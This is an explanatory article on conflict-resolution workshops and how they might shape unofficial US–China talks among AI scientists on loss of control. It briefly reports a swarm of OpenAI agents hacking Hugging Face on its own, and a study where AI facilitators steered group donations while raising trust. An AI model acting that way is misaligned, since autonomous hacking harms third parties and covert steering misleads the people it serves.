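# Facilitating problem-solving workshops between adversaries, and their use in AI risk talks among scientists

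## What a problem-solving workshop is and where it came from

A problem-solving workshop is a small, private meeting in which members of two hostile sides analyse their conflict together and look for ideas that both could accept. The participants have influence at home but do not speak for their governments. A third party, meaning a person or team from neither side, guides the discussion but makes no decisions. Social scientists developed the method from the 1960s onward for long conflicts between states and between peoples, especially the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Since 2019, American and Chinese specialists have held unofficial talks on artificial intelligence that resemble these workshops in some ways. It is still unclear how much of the older method applies to these talks, which matters to anyone planning one.

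Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track I, officials speak for their governments. In Track II, people who hold no government post meet unofficially to inform official policy. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but serving officials attend in a private capacity. A problem-solving workshop is normally Track II.

The running example is an invented meeting of twenty-four AI scientists, twelve from the United States and twelve from China. They spend two and a half days discussing loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system. Experts in the two countries define the term differently, which makes the discussion harder. Some of the scientists work for companies and some for universities, and none can promise anything on behalf of a government.

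### Not a negotiation, a mediation or a conference

Herbert Kelman, the social psychologist who gave the method its best-known form, wrote in *Interactive Problem Solving* (1998) that workshops are not negotiating sessions, do not simulate them and certainly do not replace them. Only officials with the authority to bind their governments can negotiate, and that authority makes them careful, because the other side may treat any idea they raise as a concession. Workshop participants can discuss ideas without this risk because they have no authority to make concessions. An American scientist in the invented meeting can ask what would happen if each country told the other about serious AI incidents within a day, without the question counting as an offer from the US government.

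Workshops can still be useful to negotiators. Demirdöğen (2011), in *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution*, writes that they can help bring the parties to official talks, recast an issue on which the parties are stuck, and help carry out an agreement after it is signed.

Mediation is harder to distinguish from a workshop, since it also involves an outsider. Winkler (2013), in *Interactive Conflict Resolution Using Herbert C. Kelman's Approach "Interactive Problem Solving"*, calls it the most frequent kind of third-party intervention. In mediation, the disputing parties or their representatives seek or accept outside help with a conflict they are trying to manage themselves. They can therefore usually agree to a settlement, whereas workshop participants can't. The third party in a workshop also doesn't promote a settlement. Kelman wanted the two sides to work out their own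 solution instead of receiving a finished one.

An academic conference has some of the openness of a problem-solving workshop, but it has a different task. Speakers present their work and the audience asks questions, and a visitor can go home without hearing what a colleague from the other country fears.

Rouhana, who had worked with Kelman, complained in *Interactive Conflict Resolution* that "problem-solving workshop" had become an umbrella term for activities that differ in fundamental ways. He found that some facilitators concentrate on participants' own feelings, past hurts and forgiveness, while others work on how the individuals in the room stereotype and misread one another. In the classical workshop, participants analyze the relation between their two societies, what each society needs, and what a political solution would have to provide. Better communication and trust matter there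 only because they make that analysis more productive. Rouhana also noted that people who came for political analysis may dislike a facilitator who keeps turning the talk to something else. AI scientists would probably dislike this more than most participants.

### Burton, Kelman and the standard format

The method goes back to John Burton, an Australian diplomat turned scholar, who called his version controlled communication. In Burton's model, as Rouhana describes it, decision makers on each side named participants, who were to reach a solution to the conflict and relay it to them.

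Kelman, who taught at Harvard, met Burton in the 1960s and took up the idea. From 1971 he and his colleagues ran workshops for Israelis and Palestinians under academic auspices. Demirdöğen lists parliamentarians, party activists, former diplomats and officers, journalists and scholars among the participants, along with a few graduate students who meant to go into politics. Kelman looked for people in the political mainstream who had influence but did not make policy. Most of the workshops up to the early 1990s were single meetings over a long weekend, so he was counting on the number of past participants in both political classes to grow.

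Demirdöğen credits this work with laying the groundwork for the Oslo Agreement of September 1993. That is a large claim, and Rouhana warned that practitioners have their own reasons to overestimate what such meetings achieve.

Each design has a drawback. Burton's participants had easy access to those in power, but people picked by a leader tend to watch what they say. Kelman's participants could speak more freely but had a harder time reaching decision-makers, since no minister was waiting for their report. Organisers of talks among AI scientists face the same choice. A meeting will be different if a ministry approves the participants than if a university invites them, even if half the participants are the same.

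The standard format that came out of Kelman's practice is simple:

- Three to six people come from each side. The third party is usually a team of academics who know both the theory of conflict and the region.
- Before the workshop, the third party meets each side separately and explains how the process works.
- The workshop itself lasts about two and a half days.
- The third party proposes a loose agenda. It asks participants to listen and analyse, and to hold back from assigning blame.
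- Each side sets out its concerns before anyone suggests a solution. Only then do the participants try to develop ideas together.

In that last step, it matters most that participants explain their concerns before they propose solutions. If a Chinese participant opens by proposing that neither country restrict the other's access to computing hardware, the Americans will hear a demand and look for the catch. After a morning spent discussing what each side expects to happen if it falls behind, they could at least judge the proposal as a response to those concerns.

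The invented meeting is as long as Kelman's workshops but has two to four times as many participants. With twelve people on each side, most are silent most of the time, and it becomes easy to give a speech. An organiser who wants the benefits of the small format has to recreate it within the larger meeting.

Kelman pursued two aims at once, which Demirdöğen calls educational and political. The educational aim is to change how participants see the other side and what they think is possible. The political aim, called transfer, is to bring those ideas and changed views into public debate and official policy. Kelman treated transfer as the ultimate goal. Rouhana thought the field was weakest on transfer, because most practitioners could say how they hoped a workshop would affect its participants but had little to say about how this would alter the wider conflict.

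### Needs, fears and why people have to meet

The format rests on a theory about what keeps conflicts going. Burton adopted the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that human beings share a set of basic needs, but dropped Maslow's hierarchy, which put food and safety at the bottom. He argued that people pursue identity, security, recognition and a sense of justice at the same time as material needs, and at least as persistently, so a settlement that ignores them will not hold.

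An older distinction separates conflicts over goods that the parties can divide, such as money or territory, from conflicts over things that no one will trade away, such as a people's recognition. Bargaining suits the first kind, but the second can't be resolved by bargaining over positions, meaning each side's stated demands. The underlying needs may be easier to reconcile than the demands, because one side's security does not always come at the expense of the other's. Kelman agreed with much of this and added fear as a factor, particularly fear for a group's survival. He also thought that the two kinds of conflict usually occur together, so that a dispute over land is also a dispute over safety.

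Kelman used social psychology to explain why adversaries need to meet in person rather than just read each other's newspapers, and Demirdöğen sets out the mechanisms. People prefer information that supports what they already believe and remember it better. They also put an enemy's hostile acts down to character and friendly ones down to circumstances. Suppose an American distrusts a Chinese laboratory. If it delayed a release to run more safety tests, he would conclude that the regulator must have forced it to. If it released a model early, he would blame the laboratory's character, so neither event would improve his opinion of it.

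Both sides do this, so each comes to see itself as innocent and the other as aggressive. Researchers call these matching views mirror images. They can also be self-fulfilling, because a side that expects hostility takes precautions that look hostile to the other side.

Direct conversation gives people a chance to break this circle by asking each other questions. A participant can say which of the other side's actions frightened her and hear what the other side thought it was doing. Kelman went further and argued that the parties can find out which steps would reassure each other only by interacting over their needs and fears. When they have to guess, each side tends to offer what it would find reassuring itself.

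A weakness of the theory is that it is hard to refute. One can redescribe almost any demand as a need for security or recognition, even if it is simply an attempt to get more. Export controls on chips and competition for customers look at least partly like ordinary conflicts of interest, which the parties could in principle bargain over. But an organiser can still use the narrower claim that each side misjudges what the other fears and can learn something by asking, without accepting Burton's whole picture of human nature.

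### The unofficial US–China dialogues on AI

The longest-running of the main dialogues is between the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in October 2019, and the two teams had met nine times by February 2024, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). They meet in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

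Neither institution calls this a problem-solving workshop, and the talks cover military uses of AI rather than AI risk as a whole. The participants are mostly national security specialists. They have reached shared understandings, including that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and they are compiling a glossary. The Chinese team that Tsinghua lists includes scholars of international relations, a specialist in military law, an engineer who works on human–computer interaction, two retired senior colonels and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified."

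The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a separate series, bring together senior AI scientists from China and Western countries. They resemble the invented meeting more closely because the participants research the technology itself.

There are many others. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who wrote about the talks for the newsletter *ChinaTalk* in September 2026, cites a count by the organisation Concordia AI of twelve Track II dialogues between China and the West. He also asked seven former US officials with experience of government talks with China, and six people active in Track II work on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but on nearly every topic the former officials were less hopeful that it would succeed. They gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear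 risk, and the use of new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The poll proves little, since it covered only thirteen people, whom Kimmel found through his own contacts and their referrals. But the result should worry the organisers of Track II talks, who need officials to carry their ideas into policy.

### Where the official talks stand in December 2026

Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed an official AI dialogue in November 2023. The two governments held talks in 2024, but nothing followed for two years. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, though accounts of the outcome differ slightly. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that they had agreed to launch new talks on AI safety. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, wrote that they had discussed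 the idea without formalising it.

The dialogue formally began in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20 and told reporters that the dialogue now existed. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the first session had already taken place during that month's trade consultations. Xi made a state visit to Washington within days, and the two governments then confirmed the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, still described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. That seems fair, since the leaders had agreed to talk but had not yet agreed on anything about AI.

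The two official texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly in timing and terminology. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council said "in November 2026". The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, which the White House said the leaders had agreed on, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The English version of the Chinese text uses "AI".

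It is unclear whether the November round took place. On November 11, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected a dialogue in Shenzhen at which the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct line for serious incidents. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on November 19, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention a separate dialogue session.

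Bessent afterwards named one result on AI, the two presidents' agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use it. In his remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he didn't mention a separate session either. Five days after the summit, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column on what the dialogue should discuss next, still gave November as the date of the next session. No public report of a separate round seems to have appeared by early December. Officials may have made it part of the summit, met without announcing it, or delayed it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

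For unofficial talks, the setting of the official ones matters as much as their schedule. The first official session took place inside trade consultations under a finance minister and an economic vice-premier, and the trade truce between the two countries runs only until January 10, 2027. Kimmel recalls that China suspended several dialogues, including climate talks, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. A Track II series can sometimes continue when official talks stop, and it can also supply expertise that officials lack. Kimmel points out that much of the expertise on AI risk is in companies, universities and safety organisations, and Lim and Kok describe private-sector involvement as missing from the plans for an alert system.

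### What changes when the participants are AI scientists

Kelman's workshops brought together members of two peoples whose conflict was part of their daily lives, whereas the twenty-four scientists share a profession. They read the same papers, and some will have studied or worked in the same places. This gives them a common language and a reason to respect each other before the third party has done anything. It also makes it easy to have a pleasant meeting that never reaches the conflict. Two researchers can agree in ten minutes on how to test a model for deception without discussing whether either government would believe the other's results. Rouhana's point that trust is a means and not an end applies here.

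The AI talks also differ in subject. In an ethnic conflict each side mostly fears the other, whereas losing control of AI threatens both sides and could happen without anyone intending it. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher on the team in the Brookings dialogue, told Lim and Kok that an incident alert system does not require the sides to build strategic trust first, only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities. Those shared vulnerabilities give the talks a better starting point than Kelman usually had. But fear of the other side returns as soon as anyone proposes restraint. Kimmel expects that Beijing may see ambitious safety deals as a covert way to contain China's rise. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, who heads the American company Anthropic, called for a slowdown on safety grounds but also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the United States and the world.

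A sharper difference is that scientists at AI companies have secrets to keep. An Israeli journalist or a Palestinian activist could explain what their own community feared without revealing anything that belonged to an employer. A scientist at an AI company knows things that are worth a great deal of money, and some that a government may treat as matters of national security. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying the abilities of American models by training on their output, a technique called distillation. China rejected the charge as groundless. The usual promise of confidentiality keeps speakers' names out of the newspapers but doesn't stop listeners from using what they hear. If one of the twelve Chinese scientists works for one of the accused firms, an American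 participant may have good reason to describe a safety test only in outline.

Finally, AI can change a great deal between meetings. Israelis and Palestinians who met in 1975 and again in 1985 were arguing about much the same land. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams started in 2019 with questions about weapons systems. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face on its own. A group that had met in June to discuss loss of control would have had to revise its agenda before meeting again.

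## Choosing the third party and deciding what it does

The organisers have to decide who will run the meeting before they can draft an agenda. In *Contributions of Social Psychology to The Analysis and Resolution of International Conflict*, Fisher (2008) describes the usual third party as an impartial team of three to five scholars with practical experience. He notes that practitioners disagree about what impartiality requires, as some want outsiders with no tie to either side while others accept a balanced team with some members connected to each. The longest-running US–China dialogue on AI appears to have only two co-hosts and no third party of either kind.

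### Outsiders, a balanced team or two co-hosts

An outsider has the most freedom. A facilitator from a university in Singapore, for example, could interrupt a senior American as easily as a senior Chinese participant, and each delegation could tell her things in private that it would not say in front of the other. But she may not know whom to invite, and neither government has much reason to read what she writes afterwards. An outsider can also be less neutral than her nationality suggests, for example if her institute takes money from an American AI company, and the Chinese participants will probably find out about the funding.

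A balanced team, with members from both sides, starts with better contacts and a better sense of what will offend people. But its members have to settle their own disagreements in private, or the participants will watch the team repeat their quarrel. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes an online dialogue for Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The technical team was largely American and British but included Israelis and Palestinians, and representatives of each side reviewed the wording of every question before the participants saw it. This review takes time, but it spares participants from having to take the organisers' fairness on trust.

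In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a UN conference, Ryan Hass and David Edelman describe the dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua co-lead. Both take part on the American side, and neither mentions an outside facilitator. Edelman says the talks rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Hass says some meetings seem to make no progress, and then a later one makes a lot. Brookings and Tsinghua have kept the series going through the meetings that seemed unproductive, when an outside institution with less at stake might have stopped.

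Co-hosting makes it harder to challenge what participants say, because each host also speaks for a side. Suppose an American participant in the invented meeting says that no Chinese laboratory would ever report a serious incident. If the Chinese host objects, he is defending his country, and if the American host objects, she is correcting a member of her own delegation in front of the other one. An outsider could ask what evidence would change the speaker's mind, and then put the same question to the Chinese scientists about American laboratories.

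A third party also helps before the meeting by asking each side separately what it expects. Hass calls the Biden administration's one attempt at an official AI dialogue with China "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation, which let the two sides arrive with different expectations about the agenda. Co-hosts from the two sides can agree on an agenda too, but each is likely to hear only its own side's private doubts about it.

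Organisers who already have two co-hosts could keep both institutions as conveners and bring in an outsider to chair only the sessions on needs and fears, where the hosts' double role does the most harm. If money or politics rules that out, the hosts can at least agree that each will interrupt only members of its own delegation.

### What the facilitator says

Kelman and Cohen (1976), in *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, list three kinds of intervention by the third party: theoretical inputs, content observations and process observations. These interventions, like the agenda and the ground rules, are meant to keep the discussion analytical. The sample sentences that follow are invented for the meeting of twenty-four scientists.

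A theoretical input gives participants an idea from conflict research to test against their own case. The facilitator might say, "When each side prepares for the worst, its precautions can look to the other like an attack. Has that happened with any decision to speed up training?" Participants are free to answer that the idea doesn't fit.

A content observation is about what people have said, especially a pattern or gap they may not have noticed. A facilitator might say, "Both groups have described loss of control as something that would begin in the other country's laboratories." This kind of observation is often the most useful for scientists, who can check it against their own notes.

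A process observation is a remark about how the participants are treating each other at that moment. The facilitator might say, "The Chinese group asked about testing, and the American group replied with a question about secrecy. Do your governments answer each other like this?" Without the final question, the remark would only be a complaint about manners. Rouhana holds that what happens in the room is relevant only if it helps participants understand how their two societies deal with each other. A facilitator should make such remarks rarely, and about both groups. Co-hosts can hardly make them at all, although they can offer theoretical inputs fairly easily.

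Practitioners also differ in how firmly they steer the discussion. Rouhana contrasts Jay Rothman's method, in which the third party leads participants through preset stages, with his own work alongside Kelman, in which the third party weighs its agenda against what the group is ready to discuss. Preset stages are easier to plan for twenty-four people, and a less experienced facilitator can manage them. But they leave little room to change the plan if the group reaches its real disagreement on the first morning.

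### Feelings, individuals and governments

Rouhana found three levels of workshop discussion: the intrapsychic, about participants' own feelings; the interpersonal, about how the individuals in the room see one another; and the intergroup, about the conflict between their societies.

One awkward moment can lead to any of these discussions. Suppose a Chinese scientist falls silent after an American mentions the accusation that Chinese firms copied American models. A facilitator working at the intrapsychic level would ask how the accusation made her feel. At the interpersonal level, the facilitator would ask whether the American had assumed that she was involved because she is Chinese. At the intergroup level, the facilitator would ask both delegations how such accusations affect their countries' willingness to report AI incidents to each other.

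She came to the meeting to discuss incidents. A question about her feelings exposes her in front of colleagues and competitors, and her answer is no use to anyone at home. Rouhana reports that participants may resent such questions and see them as a breach of the ground rules. He and Korper therefore argued that the level of discussion should be part of the contract between the third party and the participants. For the AI meeting, it would be enough for the organizers to state in the invitation that the discussion will concern relations between the two countries and their institutions, and that the facilitators will not ask about anyone's private feelings.

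Other practitioners would find this too strict. Rouhana writes that d'Estree and Babbitt worked in the same framework as he and Kelman but put more weight on personal experience, emotional expression and self-disclosure. They have a point, since a researcher's account of the night a model did something nobody on her team could explain may convey more about fear than an hour of analysis. But it matters a great deal whether she offers the story or the facilitator asks for it.

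### Matching the method to the stage of the conflict

Even a good facilitator can use the wrong method for a conflict. Fisher and Keashly (1991), in *The Potential Complementarity of Mediation and Consultation within a Contingency Model*, tie the choice of intervention to how far the conflict has escalated. Consultation is their term for the kind of facilitated analysis that a problem-solving workshop provides. They treat it and mediation as complements, so the practical question is which to use first.

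Fisher later gave the reasoning behind this. Every conflict has an objective part, such as competing claims to resources or power, and a subjective part, such as mistrust and misperception. The subjective part matters more as the conflict escalates. A mediator can propose a compromise to parties who merely want different things, but if each party believes that the other is out to ruin it, the same proposal will look like a trap, and someone has to address that belief first. Fisher also cites Rothman's stronger claim that negotiation and mediation can make conflicts over identity worse.

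To use the model, an organiser has to judge how far the conflict has gone, and Fisher's account of escalation offers some signs:

- In a mild conflict, people hold stereotypes and excuse their own side's behaviour. Each side mainly wants to do well for itself.
- At a middle level, threat dominates and the two sides form matching hostile images of each other. Each now wants to beat the other.
- In a severe conflict, people dehumanise the enemy, and each side wants to hurt the other even at a cost to itself.

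The US–China contest over AI looks mostly like the middle level. Some people in both countries call it a race, and each side is suspicious of the other's safety proposals, but they also trade and talk. That favours starting with a workshop, although the level can vary by topic. The two sides may be ready to bargain over how quickly to report a security hole, but before discussing chip exports they may need to spend a morning on what each thinks the other is trying to do to it.

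The model is plausible, but for a long time little evidence supported it. About a decade after Fisher and Keashly published it, Rouhana still listed it as an open question which methods work in which conflicts, and at what stage. An organiser can use the model as a reason to ask how far a conflict has escalated, but not to determine which method to use.

Another argument for joint analysis applies at any stage. Kelman, in *Conflict Resolution and Reconciliation*, distinguishes a settlement, which reflects the parties' relative power and which outsiders may broker or impose, from a resolution, which the parties work out together. He argues that a settlement lasts only as long as someone monitors it, whereas a resolution builds enough working trust to need less monitoring. This argument may not apply well to AI. A government that fears losing control of an AI system will want to check what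 the other side's laboratories are doing however much trust the scientists have built, because a laboratory can make a dangerous mistake in good faith.

### How much the facilitator has to know about AI

Fisher reports that practitioners also disagree over how much the third party should know about the conflict and how much of that knowledge it should bring into the discussion. Burton's panels made some substantive suggestions of their own. But Rouhana complains that many third parties don't care to learn a conflict's history or its latest developments, and then judge progress by how well the people in the workshop get along.

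A facilitator who knew little about AI would easily make that mistake. Suppose both delegations say that developers should test models for dangerous abilities before release. The Americans mean tests by an outside body, while the Chinese mean tests that a company runs itself and files with a regulator. A facilitator who doesn't know the difference will write down an agreement and move on, and the scientists may let it pass because the session is nearly over.

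Too much expertise also causes problems. A well-known AI researcher chairing the workshop will have published opinions on how dangerous AI is, and some of the people attending will have written against those opinions. Some participants may defer to her and others may try to win her over, when they should be talking to each other. She will also be tempted to settle technical questions herself, although her job is to help the two sides find out why they disagree.

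It therefore seems better to divide the work. An experienced facilitator leads the discussion, and a technical adviser who belongs to neither delegation asks for clarification when two people use the same word for different things. The facilitator still has to understand how companies train and test models, what a test can and cannot show, and which recent incidents everyone in the room will have read about. A fair check of whether he knows enough is to have him explain a current technical dispute to one scientist from each country before the meeting, and ask both whether he has described their view correctly.

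### When one side is stronger

Two sides can be unequal even when they have the same number of participants and the same speaking time. For example, the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. An American scientist can treat this as background to a discussion of safety, while for a Chinese colleague it may be the main subject. If the facilitator rules chips off the agenda to keep the discussion friendly, she has taken the American side, probably without noticing.

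In a 1996 article on the dilemmas that unequal power creates for third parties, Rouhana and Korper asked for a contract on the level of discussion. Power and the level of discussion are connected because a warm conversation between individuals leaves the relation between their countries unchanged, which suits whichever side is content with it. The side that wants change may have come mainly to discuss that relation. Rouhana also observes that the two sides may attend for different reasons, and that hearing directly from the other side is worth most to the side with fewer means of studying its adversary. The third party should therefore ask each delegation privately what it hopes to get from the meeting.

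Konya and colleagues ran separate dialogues with each group before the joint one. The first group had to take part without seeing anything conciliatory from the others, and the organisers chose Israeli Jews to go first because of the difference in power. They also treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a separate group, since a two-sided division might have marginalised them.

The organisers of the AI meeting could apply this idea by asking the side with less to lose on a given topic to speak first. On chips, the Americans would describe what they fear would happen without the controls before the Chinese scientists described how the controls hurt them. The Chinese scientists might go first on another topic. The third party should explain this rule to both delegations beforehand, because a correction for unequal power looks like bias to anyone who discovers it halfway through.

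### The Stirling workshop

The best-known warning about the third party's role comes from a workshop held in Stirling, Scotland, in 1972, the deadliest year of the conflict in Northern Ireland. The American psychologist Leonard Doob and his colleague William Foltz organised it for grass-roots leaders from Belfast. Doob relied on human relations training, in which members of a group learn by examining their own behaviour towards one another. Fisher concludes that Doob's use of this training in severe communal conflicts had mixed results.

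In 1974 Boehringer, Zeruolis, Bayley and colleagues attacked the workshop in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, calling it a "destructive application of group techniques to a conflict". Doob and his colleagues replied in the same volume, describing the workshop's rationale, its research and the roles of those involved. Doob and Foltz also published a study of the workshop's effect on the Belfast leaders.

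The dispute raises an ethical problem even if the organisers meant well. Human relations training loosens people's usual defences. That may be valuable in a company, but participants from Belfast had to return within days to neighbours who might regard any softening as treachery. The organisers, who were also studying the effects of their own work, could go home to a university and write about the workshop.

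An AI scientist risks less than a community leader in Belfast did, but she could still lose a job or a security clearance by saying too much. The third party should tell participants before they accept the invitation what methods it will use and whether anyone will study them. Participants should be able to decline an exercise without giving a reason. The third party would also be wise to name someone outside the team they can complain to, and to ask each of them a few weeks after the workshop whether taking part has caused any trouble.

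### What AI can do as a facilitator

Konya and colleagues describe the closest test so far of AI-assisted facilitation between real adversaries. More than a hundred peacebuilders took part in the dialogue from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. In each round they answered questions anonymously online and voted on one another's answers. An algorithm picked out the answers with support on all sides, a language model condensed these into a few clear statements, and people from each side checked the wording. Everyone then voted on the statements, with no AI involved in the count.

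The main measure was max-min agreement, the level of support for a statement in the group that supports it least. If all twelve Americans in the invented meeting and six of the twelve Chinese scientists backed a proposal, its overall support would be 75%, but its max-min score would be 50%. A large or united group therefore cannot outvote a smaller one. In the final joint round, at least 90% of every group supported each of five demands to world leaders, and at least 84% supported each of five messages to the region's residents.

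Konya and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group, so nobody knows how a dialogue without AI would have gone, and that the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part. They also warn that searching for agreement tends to favour bland statements, although the lowest-scoring statement, a demand to end occupation and settlement expansion, was not bland. The danger of blandness may be greater with AI scientists, since nearly everyone would vote to keep AI under human control and nobody would learn anything from the result.

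The language model did in a few hours a job that can take months of political drafting, but one of the most useful ideas came from people. Israeli participants had declared any justification of the October 7 attack a red line, and a small group reviewing the results worried that this would prevent any discussion of why the attack had happened. They agreed to distinguish justifying the attack, or claiming it was morally right, from explaining its causes. Participants used that distinction for the rest of the process.

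Newer experiments put a language model into live discussions, with mixed results. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people divide real donations among charities in groups of three. AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred it and said it made the discussion more inclusive, although participation was no more equal. The facilitators also shifted some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, and people reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where this steering occurred. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) cites this study and one by Alsobay and colleagues (2025) when it describes AI facilitation as popular but rarely able to improve consensus.

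Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a better result on a different kind of task. Groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates, and each member held some information that the others lacked. An LLM facilitator, which did not know the right answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives when a group seemed to agree too fast. With the facilitator, 52 of 92 groups chose correctly, compared with 15 of 46 without it. The study did not compare the LLM with a human facilitator.

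The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The hiring groups had a correct answer to find and earned a bonus if they all found it, whereas people can disagree about charities without anyone being wrong. A meeting on loss of control involves both kinds of question. Some participants also have good reasons to withhold information, and a chatbot's prompt won't make a company scientist reveal a trade secret.

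*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared AI mediators with human ones, though only with novices. The AI was significantly better at reducing negative emotion, and there was weaker evidence that it helped people find gains for both sides. It also suggested more trade-offs, which is a strength in a mediator but a fault in the third party of a workshop, who is supposed to leave solutions to the participants. AI may be better suited to preparation. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) presents a system that helps each party clarify its interests before they meet and writes a report that a human mediator can check. Its test case was a quarrel between roommates, which is very different from a dispute over export controls.

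At a meeting of AI scientists, some participants may work for the company that makes the AI facilitator. Konya and colleagues used OpenAI's models, which raised no such problem among peacebuilders. In the invented meeting, the Chinese scientists would have to assume that an American company could read whatever they said to its model, and the Americans would have to assume the same of a Chinese model. Running the model on a laptop with no internet connection would keep the discussion private, but participants could still suspect that its training had biased its summaries. The third party could keep AI out of the discussion and use it only to sort written statements that both delegations had agreed to share, with one scientist from each country checking the result before anyone else saw it.

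## Ordering plenaries, caucuses and breakout groups

A workshop starts before the participants meet, when the third party talks to each side separately. For the invented meeting, the third party could call all twenty-four scientists a month ahead and ask each what result would make the trip worthwhile, which subject has to come up, and which they can't discuss. If most of the Americans expect to compare safety tests and most of the Chinese scientists expect to talk about chip exports, the third party is better off learning this from the calls than on the first morning.

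A written briefing isn't enough. *A Critical Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Techniques* (du Pisani, 1988) says that the organisers of the 1972 Stirling workshop prepared a document for participants beforehand, explaining the workshop's purpose and design in non-technical language. Yet Winkler reports that many participants felt the organisers had not informed them correctly about the structure. A simple precaution is to ask each participant, at the end of the call, to describe the coming meeting in their own words.

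### What went wrong before the talks of May 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Ryan Hass criticised the preparation for these talks in the Brookings podcast and said the two sides had expected different results.

The South China Morning Post (2024) reported that the two sides had held several conversations about the agenda since the previous November. China Daily's *China, US to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed the agreed topics as the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", which allowed each side to raise whatever it liked.

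Their accounts of the meeting show how differently they used this freedom. In the Chinese readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, China called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and objected sternly to American restrictions on its AI sector. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024) mentions neither the United Nations nor the restrictions. It describes talks on risk and safety at which the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. A foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese team, while two technology specialists led the American one. This suggests that China saw the meeting as part of its wider relationship with the United States, which saw it as a discussion of a technology.

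No Chinese account of the preparations seems to be public. Chinese observers cited in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* instead blame Washington's insistence on treating AI as a field of competition. If they are right, better preparation would not have ended the dispute over restrictions. But the two sides could have scheduled time for it in advance, so that the Americans expected it and the Chinese knew they would be heard.

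Two sides in unofficial talks can agree on a heading such as "AI risk" without agreeing on anything else. Before anyone arranges travel, the third party should therefore ask both sides to write down, for each agenda item, the question they want to discuss and what they would count as a useful answer, and then show each side the other's reply.

### Opening and ground rules

The opening session should be short, because welcome speeches can easily take up half a morning. Its purpose is to get everyone to accept the same rules in front of one another. Kaufman, in *Toward Innovative Solutions*, a manual for such workshops, suggests rules against personal attacks and interruptions, and advises organisers to check that the participants agree on them. AI scientists need a few more:

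- Nobody tells outsiders who said what.
- Anyone may decline a question about unpublished work without giving a reason.
- Raising an idea commits nobody to it, including the person who raised it.
- Anyone may ask for a caucus, a session with one side alone, and the facilitator decides when to hold it.

The second rule matters because of trade secrets. Without it, a company scientist who refuses to answer looks evasive, and one who answers may get into trouble with their employer. The third party should send out the rules beforehand, so that participants can ask their employers about them.

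### Plenaries and the arithmetic of speaking time

A plenary is the right format for each side's first account of its concerns, because everyone hears it at the same time and nobody has to rely on a colleague's version.

Plenaries give each participant little time to speak. If the twenty-four scientists share a 90-minute plenary equally, each gets 3.75 minutes, compared with 15 minutes in a group of six that meets for the same time. Consecutive interpretation would roughly halve both figures. In under four minutes a person can state an opinion, but can hardly explain it, take a question and reconsider. So people prepare statements, as they would for a conference.

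John Burton's 1966 workshop on Cyprus, as Winkler describes it, was small enough to do everything in one room, with two Greek Cypriots, two Turkish Cypriots and six social scientists. The Cypriots first gave their own views of the conflict, and the scholars only asked for details. The scholars then introduced general models of conflict, and the Cypriots tried them on their own case before the group considered ways forward. A larger meeting can follow the same order, but it has to move between plenaries and smaller groups.

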